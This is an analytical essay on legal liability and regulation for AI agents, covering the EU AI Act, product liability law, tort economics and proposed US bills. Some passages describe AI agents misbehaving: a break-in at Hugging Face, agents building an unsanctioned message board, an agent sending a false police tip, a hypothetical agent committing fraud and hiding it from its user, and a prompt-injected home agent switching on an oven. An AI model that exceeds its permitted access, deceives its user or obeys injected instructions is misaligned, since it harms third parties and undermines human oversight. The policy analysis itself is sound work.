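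High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers new copies of the same type and model, so a provider can keep selling an old design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Developers often replace an agent's underlying model within months, so how long the exemption lasts for a typical agent will depend on which updates count as significant.

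### Whether the invoice agent is high-risk

An AI system is high-risk under the Act in two cases. The first is when it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment before sale. The invoice agent is neither. The second is when its intended purpose is one of the uses listed in Annex III. The areas covered include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* also lists biometrics, migration and access to essential services.

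Paying a company's suppliers isn't among these uses. The law firm Arthur Cox reads the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (May 2026) to mean that a system whose purpose lies outside the listed uses cannot be high-risk under Annex III. Articles 9, 14 and 15 would therefore not apply to the invoice agent even after December 2027, although it could move large sums without anyone's approval. The draft guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Act's text supports the same conclusion.

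The result could change if the furniture maker's agent also scored private customers' creditworthiness before letting them pay in instalments, because that part of its work would fall within a listed use. The draft guidelines treat combinations of agents as a whole, which should make it harder for a builder to avoid the duties by giving the scoring to a separate agent. Hogan Lovells, another law firm, notes that human oversight, such as having an employee approve each decision, doesn't exempt a system on its own. It may, however, help to show that the system performs only a narrow procedural task, which can qualify for an exemption.

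The hardest case is an agent sold for general office work. Hogan Lovells warns that providers and deployers of general-purpose technologies, including agents, could become subject to the high-risk duties. The developer may be able to avoid this by stating a narrower purpose. If a customer then changes the purpose to a high-risk one, the provider's duties, including the duty to design safely, pass to the customer, even though it didn't design the agent. The original developer doesn't have to help the customer comply if it clearly ruled out such a change.

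The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the existing definitions are broad enough to cover them, and describes the Commission's thinking on agents as preliminary. The July amendments mention "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes for the organisations that assess high-risk systems. *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the Act covers agents mainly through its rules on general-purpose AI.

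Some of those rules apply to the company that supplies the agent's model. Every provider of a general-purpose model, which can perform many different tasks, must keep certain documentation. Providers of the most advanced models, those that may pose a "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce the danger of large-scale harm. A model's autonomy and use of tools can be factors in whether it belongs in this group. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and offensive hacking among the risks these providers must address, and both are relevant to what happened at Hugging Face.

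A forged invoice for $40,000 is far too small to count as large-scale harm. The duties also fall on the model's provider, not the agent's builder. The AI Act doesn't require the builder of an ordinary invoice agent to install a payment check. The builder must obey the Act's bans on harmful manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people, and transparency rules may apply if the agent writes to suppliers, but none of these rules limits whom the agent can pay.

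### Singapore's framework for agents

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. The framework advises organisations to assess and limit risks in advance by choosing suitable uses for agents and restricting their autonomy and access to tools and data. It also recommends technical controls and human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action.

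This advice fits the invoice agent much better than the AI Act does. The furniture maker would decide before the agent started work which accounts it could use and which payments needed an employee's consent. But the framework is voluntary. Although it can help a careful builder choose limits and gives customers something to demand, it doesn't stop a competitor from selling an agent without such limits.

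### Outcomes, processes and specific blocks

Critics can object that most of these laws don't require interlocks. The microwave rule requires at least two and specifies what must happen when one fails, but Article 9 of the AI Act requires a process for managing risk, and Article 15 requires a level of resilience. A provider could comply with both articles without fitting any interlocks if it judged the remaining risk acceptable and the regulator agreed.

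In two places, the AI Act comes close to requiring a specific block. When a deployer uses a system to identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, Article 14 forbids any action based on a match until at least two competent people have confirmed it separately. Exceptions include some police and border work. From 2 December 2026, the Act also bans AI systems that foreseeably produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, unless the provider has adequate safeguards to prevent this reliably. The provider can choose the safeguards, and the suggested measures include training the model to refuse, which is not an interlock.

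Legislators have good reasons to leave such choices open. A law that required lists of approved bank accounts wouldn't stop an agent from deleting records, and it might prevent a builder from using a better safeguard. European product law usually sets the goal and leaves the details to *harmonised standards*, technical documents that manufacturers can follow to be presumed compliant. An inspector can then check for specific features even though the law doesn't name them.

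For AI, though, many of those details don't exist yet. Delays in writing the standards were one reason for postponing the high-risk duties, and EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that no harmonised standards on AI are available under that regulation either. Until such standards are available, providers have wide discretion over what counts as adequate design, and inspectors have less to test. The objection is therefore largely right about the AI Act as it stands, but it is weaker against the Machinery Regulation, which explicitly requires interlocks on certain guards and sets a firm limit on what a self-evolving machine may do.

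The rule on guards could serve as a model for agents because it specifies how the block must behave without naming a particular switch or sensor. An equivalent rule for payments might require the software to refuse the first payment to any account until a person confirms it, and to refuse all payments if the check stops working. An inspector could test both requirements before sale, and the builder could choose how to meet them. Legislators would still have to decide which other actions, such as deleting records or sending out private data, were dangerous enough to need their own rules.

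## The case for making developers pay for harm

Supporters of liability would let developers decide which of an agent's actions need an interlock. They argue mainly from economics, which can be used to work out how much care a developer should take and when the developer will choose to take it.

### Adding up care and accidents

Economists who study accident law count the cost of preventing accidents as well as the cost of the accidents themselves. The standard model appears in Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the field. Let *x* be the amount a company spends on care, *h* the harm an accident would do, and *p(x)* the chance of an accident, which falls as *x* rises. The expected cost to society is

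*x* + *p(x)h*

and the best level of care is the one that makes this total smallest. Past that point, another dollar of care prevents less than a dollar of expected harm.

In this model, a company that never pays for accidents has no financial reason to spend anything on care. If it has to pay *h* every time it causes an accident, it bears the full cost, *x* + *p(x)h*. The cheapest choice for the company is then also the cheapest for society, and no public authority has to work out what that choice is.

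Suppose a developer is preparing an invoice agent for a bookkeeping company that pays bills for hundreds of small firms. A successful fraud would cost those firms $10 million. The developer can choose among three designs. Design A has no safety features. Design B gives the model written instructions and has staff monitor its payments. Design C has a payment cap and requires a second person to approve anything above it, so it is the only design with an interlock.

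| Design | Spending on care | Chance of the fraud | Total cost if harm is $10 million | Total cost if harm is $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: no safety features | $0 | 5% | $500,000 | $50,000 |
| B: instructions and monitoring | $100,000 | 2% | $300,000 | $120,000 |
| C: payment cap and second approval | $250,000 | 0.4% | $290,000 | $254,000 |

If a fraud would cost $10 million, a developer that expects to pay for all the harm will choose C, even though no law requires payment caps. If the customer is much smaller and a fraud would cost only $1 million, the developer will choose A. That is also the right choice for society, because C would cost $250,000 and prevent only $46,000 of expected harm. A law that required C in every invoice agent would waste $204,000 on each customer of this size.

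When the harm is between about $3.3 million and $9.4 million, B is the cheapest option. Even then, European machinery law would put a feasible technical safeguard ahead of instructions. Liability gives developers a reason to choose whichever option is cheapest overall, which won't always be an interlock.

Even at $10 million, C beats B by only $10,000. A developer that expected to pay less than about 94% of the harm would choose B, so the choice depends heavily on whether victims can collect.

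The model also shows why supporters think the developer should choose the design. Suppose its engineers think of a fourth design, which confirms every changed bank account through contact details already on file. It costs $120,000 and lowers the risk to 0.8%, for a total of $200,000. A developer that pays for harm will adopt it, but a law that named caps and second approvals would still require C. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, argues that companies under detailed regulation have little reason to do more than it requires, whereas liability keeps rewarding them for finding cheap precautions.

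This argument assumes that the developer estimates the risks well. If the developer thought design B carried a risk of 1.5% instead of 2%, it would calculate a total of $250,000 and wrongly prefer B to C. Developers can be wrong about their own systems, as OpenAI's leaders were when they missed their agents' message board. The case for liability depends on developers being wrong less often than regulators, or at least correcting their mistakes sooner.

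### The Hand formula and what a court can see

In a negligence case, a court has to decide what reasonable care would have been. The best-known test comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 American case. A loaded barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while the employee who looked after it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability of an accident (*P*), the size of the loss (*L*) and the burden of adequate precautions. Under the *Hand formula*, a party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden is less than *P* × *L*.

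Few precautions remove a risk completely, so economists compare the cost of each extra precaution with the expected harm it prevents. In the $10 million example, moving from A to B costs $100,000 and prevents $300,000 of expected harm, so a developer that sells A is negligent. Moving from B to C costs another $150,000 and prevents another $160,000 of expected harm, so a developer that sells B is negligent too. Reasonable care therefore means selling design C, which also minimises the total cost.

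A developer that knows this will choose C under negligence too. With C it spends $250,000 and owes nothing if a fraud happens anyway, while with B it can expect to pay $300,000 in care and damages. Shavell credits Brown (1973) with proving that both rules lead to the best level of care. The rules differ in that the small firms bear the remaining 0.4% risk under negligence, while the developer bears it under strict liability.

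In this example, negligence gives the developer a stronger incentive to fit C than strict liability does, because fitting C removes its liability completely. If the developer expected to pay only 80% of the damages it owed, it would still choose C under negligence but would switch to B under strict liability. Negligence loses this advantage if the court sets the wrong standard of care.

A court needs a great deal of information to set the negligence standard correctly. Under strict liability, as Shavell explains, it needs to observe only the harm, though it must also find that the defendant caused it. Under negligence, it must also determine both the best level of care and the level the developer took. If the court put the risk of design C at 0.6% instead of 0.4%, it would conclude that C prevented only $140,000 of harm at a cost of $150,000 and would excuse a developer that sold B. Few courts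 could distinguish a 0.4% risk from a 0.6% risk after a single fraud.

Courts also can't observe some precautions. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. A court can't make that part of the legal standard, so a negligence rule does nothing to encourage it. A driver who pays for every accident, however, has a reason to look. For an agent, the equivalent might be how many forged invoices the developer tried on the model before release, or which training data the developer left out.

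The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, relies on this point when it argues that proving negligence or a defect is an impossible burden for victims because a few developers hold the evidence about design and training. "Impossible" is probably too strong. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that a court can sometimes infer fault from the accident alone (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026). If a self-driving car runs a red light, nobody needs to examine its software to conclude that something was wrong.

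Negligence works better for interlocks than this argument suggests. A payment cap is one of the easiest precautions to see, because a court can check whether the software refused large payments, and the victim's lawyer can point to a competitor that fitted a cap. Strict liability helps more with the surrounding work, such as testing whether an agent can get around the interlock, and with the decision to sell the agent at all.

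### How widely developers sell their agents

A careful driver can still hit a pedestrian, and the risk grows with every mile. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, distinguishes the amount of driving, which he calls the *activity level*, from the care a driver takes on each trip. In one of his examples, taxi drivers who take due care owe nothing under negligence to the pedestrians they injure. Competition keeps fares down to the cost of running a taxi, which excludes those injuries, so people take too many rides. Under strict liability, fares rise to cover the expected injuries, and people take fewer rides.

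The same reasoning applies to the bookkeeping agent. Even with design C, each contract carries $40,000 of expected harm. If we ignore the agent's other costs and assume that competition keeps the price equal to the developer's cost, the price under negligence is $250,000, and a bookkeeping company that values the agent at $270,000 will buy it. Under strict liability the price is $290,000, so the company will keep its human clerks. This is better for society, because the agent would cost $290,000 in care and accidents to provide a benefit of $270,000.

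Courts could in principle ask whether a developer sold its agent too widely, but they seldom ask this about other products. Software also spreads more easily than taxis, because a developer can supply another thousand customers without hiring drivers. Strict liability would give developers a reason to keep an agent out of uses where the remaining risk exceeds the benefit.

This matters most when the victims are strangers to the developer, like the small firms in the example. If the victim is the customer and knows how risky each agent is, it will add the expected loss to the price and buy whichever agent is cheaper overall, so developers have a reason to be careful even without liability. Customers rarely know that much. Shavell imagines diners who know how often restaurants in general cause food poisoning but can't judge any one kitchen. No restaurant spends more on hygiene, because it couldn't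 charge more for its meals. Buyers of invoice agents face much the same problem if they can't tell a well-tested payment check from a poor one.

Strict liability solves that problem only for harm that money can compensate for. It also gives victims less reason to be careful if they are sure of full compensation. The furniture maker might connect its main bank account to an agent that needed access only to a small one.

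The usual solution is a defence of *contributory negligence*, which in Shavell's version denies compensation to a victim who took too little care. This gives both sides a reason to be careful, but the court then has to judge the victim's conduct, which makes strict liability less simple. Shavell also proves that no rule based only on care and harm can lead both sides to the right amount of activity. Strict liability is therefore most attractive when victims can do little to protect themselves, such as when a supplier's bank details leak from a customer's agent.

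### Gabriel Weil's proposal

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has made the fullest case for applying strict liability to AI developers. He starts by arguing that courts examine care narrowly in practice. If someone driving an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or a lighter car would have been enough. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way. They would check whether a company used well-established safety techniques, but probably not whether it should have built such a capable system while those techniques were so limited.

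Weil also thinks liability works better than regulation when people disagree about risk. Some experts expect catastrophe from advanced AI and others think the danger is exaggerated, so legislators can't agree on how strict the rules should be. Liability doesn't require them to agree, because the amount developers pay will depend on how much harm occurs. If the danger is real, they will pay a lot, which gives them a reason to prepare. This argument is persuasive for harms that courts can compensate, but less so for a catastrophe, because waiting to find out who is right is dangerous.

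One of his examples shows how present law could leave victims with nothing. A user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that the easiest way is to send fraudulent emails and steal people's identities, and it hides this from the user. The user has not been careless, and the victims can recover from the developer only if they identify a specific precaution that would have prevented the fraud, which may not exist. Axios describes a milder case from Australia, in which a man asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else.

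Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, Senate Bill 358, to close this gap. The victim would have to show that the agent's conduct would be a *tort*, a wrong for which the victim can sue, if a human had done it. The victim would also have to show that neither the user nor any company that adapted the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. The model's developer would then have to pay, however careful it had been. Some torts depend on state of mind, so a court would presume that the agent had whatever state of mind the court would infer in a human who behaved the same way. The developer could try to rebut that presumption.

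The bill's liability is narrower than strict liability in Shavell's model, in which the developer pays for every accident it causes. If a forged invoice would have fooled a careful human clerk, the agent that paid it has arguably committed no tort, and the victim would bear the loss. The bill would therefore give developers less reason than strict liability would to build agents that are safer than a competent person.

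Ordinary damages can't deter a disaster so large that the company responsible could never pay for it. In an earlier paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposes that courts award *punitive damages*, which exceed the victim's loss, when an accident did limited harm but could easily have been catastrophic. The developer would then pay for part of the catastrophic risk in advance, while it still had the money.

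A hypothetical example shows how large such an award might be. Suppose that releasing a model carries a 1% chance of a minor accident and a 0.01% chance that the same flaw causes $100 billion of harm, of which the developer could pay only $10 billion. The unpaid $90 billion adds 0.0001 × $90 billion, or $9 million, to the expected cost of the release. Since the minor accident happens only once in a hundred releases, a court would have to add $9 million ÷ 0.01, or $900 million, to the damages for it.

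The method's weakness is its reliance on the 0.01% estimate. A court that thought the catastrophe ten times less likely would add only $90 million in damages. Strict liability is attractive partly because courts don't have to estimate such probabilities, but these extra damages would require them to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. The method also works only if minor accidents come first and someone traces them to the flaw. The July break-in might qualify as a near miss, but expert witnesses would probably disagree by far more than a factor of ten about how much worse it could have been.

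### The White House and existing law

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

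Bessent was partly responding to the AI companies, some of whose leaders had asked the government to help slow development. He accused them of warning about a 10% chance of destroying the world while asking for a "liability shield". Bessent replied that the companies "can slow down any time they want to" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). He also held OpenAI's management responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

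In terms of the precaution model, Bessent wants developers to bear *h* and choose *x* for themselves. But existing law may not make them bear *h*. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if the courts regard AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to prove negligence. Calo thinks that could still push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security. Bessent's statement that creators are liable for what they build is closer to strict liability than to the law he wants to keep.

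The administration has also moved slightly towards a mandate. In October Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that one of its research agents had sent a false tip about a murder case to the Philadelphia police and tried to fill in visa applications. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force responded by warning companies to disclose such incidents immediately and repair any harm. Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, notes that the warning didn't specify the consequences of ignoring it. According to Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, the warning was the closest the administration had come to requiring anything of AI companies. Victims who want to sue also depend on such disclosures.

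### Bills that would change the law

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, wants Congress to go further. On 7 October she released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act (Targeted News Service). Stanciuc reports that it would hold developers responsible for harm by their agents even if the developers had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026) writes in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Market pressure protects third parties least.

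A bipartisan bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy is closer to negligence. It would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, so a court would have to decide which limits were reasonable. Hawley and the Democratic senator Dick Durbin are sponsoring the AI LEAD Act, which would apply product liability law to AI systems, including claims for defective design. A summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee, *AI LEAD Act*, presents this as a way to make companies design for safety instead of putting a quick release first.

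The strictest proposal is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for state legislatures. It would declare developing, training and releasing the most powerful models an "abnormally dangerous activity". American courts already apply strict liability to activities in this category, such as blasting. A developer could not defend itself by showing that the model had acted on its own or contrary to its design.

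The bill covers only catastrophic harm, and only developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run. It defines catastrophic harm as at least 100 deaths, serious injury or illness for at least 500 people, more than $1 billion of property damage within a year, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The $10 million fraud in the example would fall far below the threshold. The Hugging Face break-in would too, even at the $100 million the company asked for, unless a court treated its systems as critical infrastructure. Other law would still apply to smaller harms. The institute has also drafted a product liability bill that would divide responsibility between developers and deployers according to how much each contributed (Future of Life Institute, 2026).

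Under the catastrophic harm bill, only the model's developer pays. The bill exempts deployers and companies that build agents on someone else's model, though other laws may still make them liable. It also cancels any contract that would make them reimburse the developer. The institute justifies this by saying that large developers use contracts to shift liability to small companies that can do little to test or repair a model.

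That is true of the model's training, but the agent's builder sets the controls around the model, so it can often prevent an accident more cheaply than the model's developer can. Economists call such a party the *least-cost avoider*. Under this bill, the developer would have to use its influence over the builder, for example by refusing to supply its model for any agent that could make large payments without approval.

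### Is it too early?

Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, argues that relying on existing accident law would be premature. By Weil's account, Frazier's reasons are that social norms about AI are still forming and that judges lack the expertise to apply liability consistently. This is a serious objection to negligence liability, because a court that asks what a reasonable developer would have done needs some accepted practice to compare the developer's conduct with. Calo agrees that the norms are still emerging.

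Strict liability mostly avoids the problem, because the court doesn't judge the developer's practices. Paul Ohm, who urged Congress to adopt it, also told senators that the common law is "flexible and adaptable enough" to apply old principles to new situations, Roll Call reports. The legal scholar Herbosch goes further, arguing that existing law can handle most AI cases, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*. Herbosch says the problem of proving what caused a harm resembles one that courts already face in medical malpractice.

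Early liability may also lead some developers to look less carefully for dangers. Under negligence, a developer that finds a danger creates evidence that a victim can later use against it. OpenAI saw the message board early, for example, and that could hurt the company in court more than ignorance would have.

Ramakrishnan (2026), in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, calls liability alone "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse" for governing the most advanced AI, because society depends so heavily on developers to discover the risks. He wants public institutions or neutral experts to check that developers are investigating properly. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes an approach that would reverse the incentive to avoid looking for risks by giving companies immunity in return for outside audits and openness about their practices. Immunity would encourage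 disclosure, but it would also remove *h* from the developer's calculation. Strict liability weakens the incentive to avoid looking, because a developer owes the same amount whether or not it knew of the danger, and finding the danger early gives it a chance to prevent the harm.

### Is it too unpredictable?

A developer can't plan its safety spending without knowing when it will have to pay damages. Frazier warns of dozens of state laws with unclear requirements. Weil replies that the basic elements of negligence are similar in every state, and that strict liability has no compliance rules to vary by state. In any state, the developer has to make the agent safe enough to be worth the damages it may have to pay.

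That answers only part of the objection. States could still differ on which harms count, how to divide the loss among several companies and how large an award can be, so a developer under strict liability would know that it has to pay but not how much. Keeping existing law, as the White House prefers, wouldn't give developers certainty either. Eastland reports few precedents on who pays for the acts of rogue agents or how careful developers have to be. A clear statute might therefore be easier to plan for.

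Developers might also withhold useful products. Weil replies that if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, companies will have good reason to build it even when they pay for the harm. This is right as long as the developer can charge for most of the benefit. In the earlier example, the bookkeeping company valued the agent at $270,000 and strict liability raised the price to $290,000. Now suppose the agent also saves the company's clients $30,000 by paying their bills on time. The total benefit is $300,000, so the agent is worth having, but the bookkeeping company won't buy it unless it can recover some of that saving from its clients. Herbosch names benefits to third parties as one of the two areas where AI creates distinctive problems for liability.

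### Open models

The gap between benefit and revenue is widest for open models, whose weights anyone can download and run. A company that gives a model away can't charge a price that covers the expected harm. It also can't filter requests or cut off a dangerous user, so it has to take all its safety measures before release. Kahn lists the possible loss of open development among the main drawbacks of strict liability.

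Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, the developer of an open model would be liable for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe that the model, or another model derived from it, caused within five years of release. Universities and companies that only use the model would be exempt, and the computing threshold would exclude small developers. Even so, a large company might reasonably decide against releasing an open model that brought in no direct income but made it responsible for strangers' actions for five years.

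Supporters can reply that this is how liability ought to work. Releasing a model that nobody can recall deserves more care than selling a service that its maker can switch off. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has warned of a "tidal wave of cybersecurity problems" from powerful open models, though his company competes with them. If the danger is that large, fewer open releases would be a benefit. If it is small, the developer would pay little in damages under strict liability, but fear of a very large award could still discourage it from releasing a useful model.

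Developers could also sell access to closed models less often. Kahn suggests that strict liability might push AI companies into their customers' markets. A developer that has to pay for harm caused by whatever its customers build may prefer to sell the finished invoice agent itself. It would then control the tools, the caps and the approval steps, which could make the agent safer, but the bookkeeping company would have fewer suppliers to choose from.

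## When a missing interlock makes a developer liable

In the economic model of strict liability, a developer pays for whatever harm its agent does. In practice, a victim can recover only losses that a legal rule covers, and existing rules cover much less than the model assumes. The furniture maker that lost $40,000 on a forged invoice would probably recover little under product liability law in either the European Union or the United States, even if it could prove that an ordinary payment check would have stopped the transfer.

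The law is more favorable to claimants when an agent does physical damage. Suppose a developer sells a household agent that reads a family's email and controls its appliances. A hidden instruction in an email makes the agent switch on the oven while nobody is home, and the resulting fire does $60,000 of damage. A rival's agent has an interlock that would have prevented the fire, because its software sends the start command only after someone in the kitchen presses a button. The family has a good claim against the developer in the EU and a reasonable one in most American states.

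### The Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for certain kinds of damage from defective products, even if they were not careless. It replaces a 1985 law that left doubt about whether software was a product. The new directive counts software as a product (Article 4), whether customers install it or use it over the internet, and AI developers count as manufacturers. The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into an agent it sells is liable for defects in the whole product.

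The new directive covers products first sold or used in the EU from 9 December 2026, and the 1985 law still covers older ones. The original text applied to products placed on the market after 9 December, but a correction changed this to after 8 December, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm update. An older agent can come under the new directive if its maker substantially modifies it, because it then counts as a new product. If a developer sold an agent in November 2026 that could only read invoices, and an update in January 2027 let it pay them, the January version would probably come under the new directive.

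Member states have to write the directive into national law by 9 December. By Reed Smith's count in about August, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states, including Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, had drafts. Seven, including France, had taken only first steps, and the firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Some of these states have probably acted since. If a state misses the deadline, its courts have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, but a victim can't enforce the directive directly against a private company.

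### What counts as a defect

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The court considers what the public at large may expect. The family doesn't have to show that the developer was careless, but the developer isn't liable for every accident. If its agent had the kitchen button and a fire started anyway through a very unlikely failure, a court might find that the agent was as safe as anyone could expect, and the family would bear the loss. The directive's liability is therefore narrower than strict liability in Shavell's model.

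Several factors that courts must consider help a victim who complains of a missing interlock. One is the product's reasonably foreseeable use, which includes foreseeable lapses of concentration. A developer can't assume the family will watch every command the agent sends. A warning doesn't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a line in the manual about hidden instructions would not protect the developer from liability. Courts must also consider a product's ability to learn after sale. The directive's introductory notes, which guide its interpretation, add that a manufacturer that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for harm the behaviour causes.

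The developer stays fully liable even though an attacker wrote the email, because Article 13 doesn't reduce liability when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage. The family's own fault can reduce the compensation, for example if they ignored an update that would have blocked the attack.

In Europe, the rival's kitchen button alone would not prove a defect. Article 7(3) prevents a court from finding a product defective just because a better one exists. The family could still use the rival's product to show what people have come to expect. That argument is weak if only one small company sells the interlock but becomes strong once most companies do, so the directive puts less pressure on the first developers to adopt an interlock than on the last.

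The test is also vague for a product as new as an agent. A developer could argue that everyone knows agents make mistakes, so nobody is entitled to expect much from them. The word "entitled" limits that argument, since it lets a court decide how safe the product should have been. But until courts have decided some cases, neither side can predict how much safety they will require.

### Updates and parts from other companies

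Manufacturers normally escape liability if they can show that a defect probably arose after they sold the product. Article 11 removes this defence when the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, or from a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe. A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates, and almost all agent developers can.

Suppose the household agent did have a kitchen button in January, but researchers published a way to fake the button press in March, the developer didn't respond, and the fire happened in June. The directive doesn't require the developer to supply updates, but it makes the developer liable for damage that results from not supplying them. A victim generally has ten years from the product's first sale to bring a claim, and three years from learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. A developer that stops maintaining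 an agent after two years could face claims for another eight.

More than one company can be liable for a missing interlock. The company that built the household agent probably bought its model from someone else. Under Article 8, the maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the finished product, and the family can claim the full amount from either. The model's developer has a defence if the defect is attributable to the design of the finished product. It could argue that any model may occasionally obey a hidden instruction, and that the agent's builder gave the model control of an oven without a check. If a court agreed, the builder alone would pay. That would be sensible, because the builder was the company that could have fitted the interlock.

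Someone who substantially modifies a product and then sells it also becomes liable as its manufacturer. A dealer that removed the kitchen button and resold the agent as a more convenient version would be liable for fires the removal caused.

### How a victim proves the defect

The victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. A family can't inspect the agent's code or the developer's test results, so Article 9 requires the developer to disclose relevant evidence once the family has presented enough facts to make its claim plausible. Courts must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and they can protect trade secrets. They can also order the developer to present the evidence in an understandable form, even if that means preparing new documents. In the oven case, the family might get a readable list of the agent's tool calls instead of raw logs.

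Article 10 also requires the court to presume a defect if the developer fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, or if the damage came from an "obvious malfunction" during foreseeable use. Switching on an oven in an empty house looks like an obvious malfunction, though the developer could reply that the agent was following an instruction.

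This last presumption makes mandates useful to victims. If the law required a confirmation step before an agent could start a heating appliance, the family would only have to show that the step was missing. The AI Act's duties on risk management and resilience could help victims of high-risk systems in the same way once those duties apply, but they don't cover the invoice agent. A developer that breaks no safety rule gains much less, because it has a complete defence only if complying with the law caused the defect.

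If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure, the family needs to show only that a defect was likely. It can show this difficulty without explaining how the model works. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, for example by proving that a faulty thermostat had started the oven. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", and that courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this.

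### What nobody could have discovered

The main remaining defence is that the defect could not have been discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a developer can't rely on its own ignorance. If the developer still controls the product after the sale, knowledge that becomes accessible during that time also counts.

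This defence wouldn't help the developer in the oven case. Researchers had described hidden instructions for years before December 2026, and had published several ways to block the resulting actions. The cost of a remedy is also irrelevant to the defence, which depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect. It would be more useful against a failure nobody had seen before. Before May 2026, for instance, a developer might have argued that nobody could have foreseen that hundreds of isolated agents would build their own message board. That argument has been much harder to make since METR published its investigation.

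States may keep or introduce laws that remove the defence. Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany will keep it except for genetically engineered products. If a developer sells throughout the EU, its liability for the same unknown flaw will therefore vary by country.

### The losses left out

The directive's largest gap is in the damage it covers. Only natural persons can claim, not companies. Article 6 covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used for work.

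The rules for property and data differ slightly. If a self-employed carpenter keeps customer orders and family photographs on a laptop, and an agent's mistake ruins it, the carpenter can claim for the laptop and the photographs but not the orders. The carpenter may get no compensation for the photographs if a free backup exists.

Purely financial loss does not give anyone a claim under the directive. A family whose household agent sends $5,000 to a fraudster therefore has no claim. Neither does the furniture maker, which lost only money and would be excluded anyway because it is a company. Privacy violations don't trigger liability under the directive either, although victims may have claims under data protection law. The directive therefore covers the oven fire but does not cover the two mistakes an office agent is most likely to make, which are paying the wrong person and sending information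 to the wrong place.

Where the directive does apply, the developer must compensate for all material losses that follow from the damage, such as a hotel bill after the fire. Neither a contract nor national law can cap the amount.

A second European law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped some of the people whom this one leaves out. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022 for claims based on fault. The directive would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what an AI system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

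The furniture maker probably lost little by this. The proposal would have made fault easier to prove, but it left each country to decide which losses to compensate. French law generally allows claims for purely financial loss caused by someone's fault, while the main German rule on accidents generally doesn't. The invoice agent also isn't high-risk, so the disclosure rules wouldn't have covered it. For a business customer in the EU, the contract with the developer usually matters more than either directive.

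### The reasonable alternative design

American accident law is mostly state law, so the answer can vary by state. In a negligence case, the family would have to show that a reasonably careful developer would have fitted the kitchen button or some equivalent. In a product liability case, it would have to show a design defect. The most influential definition comes from the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars whose summaries of the law many courts follow. Its 1998 *Restatement* on product liability treats a design as defective if a *reasonable alternative design* would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk and leaving out that alternative makes the product not reasonably safe.

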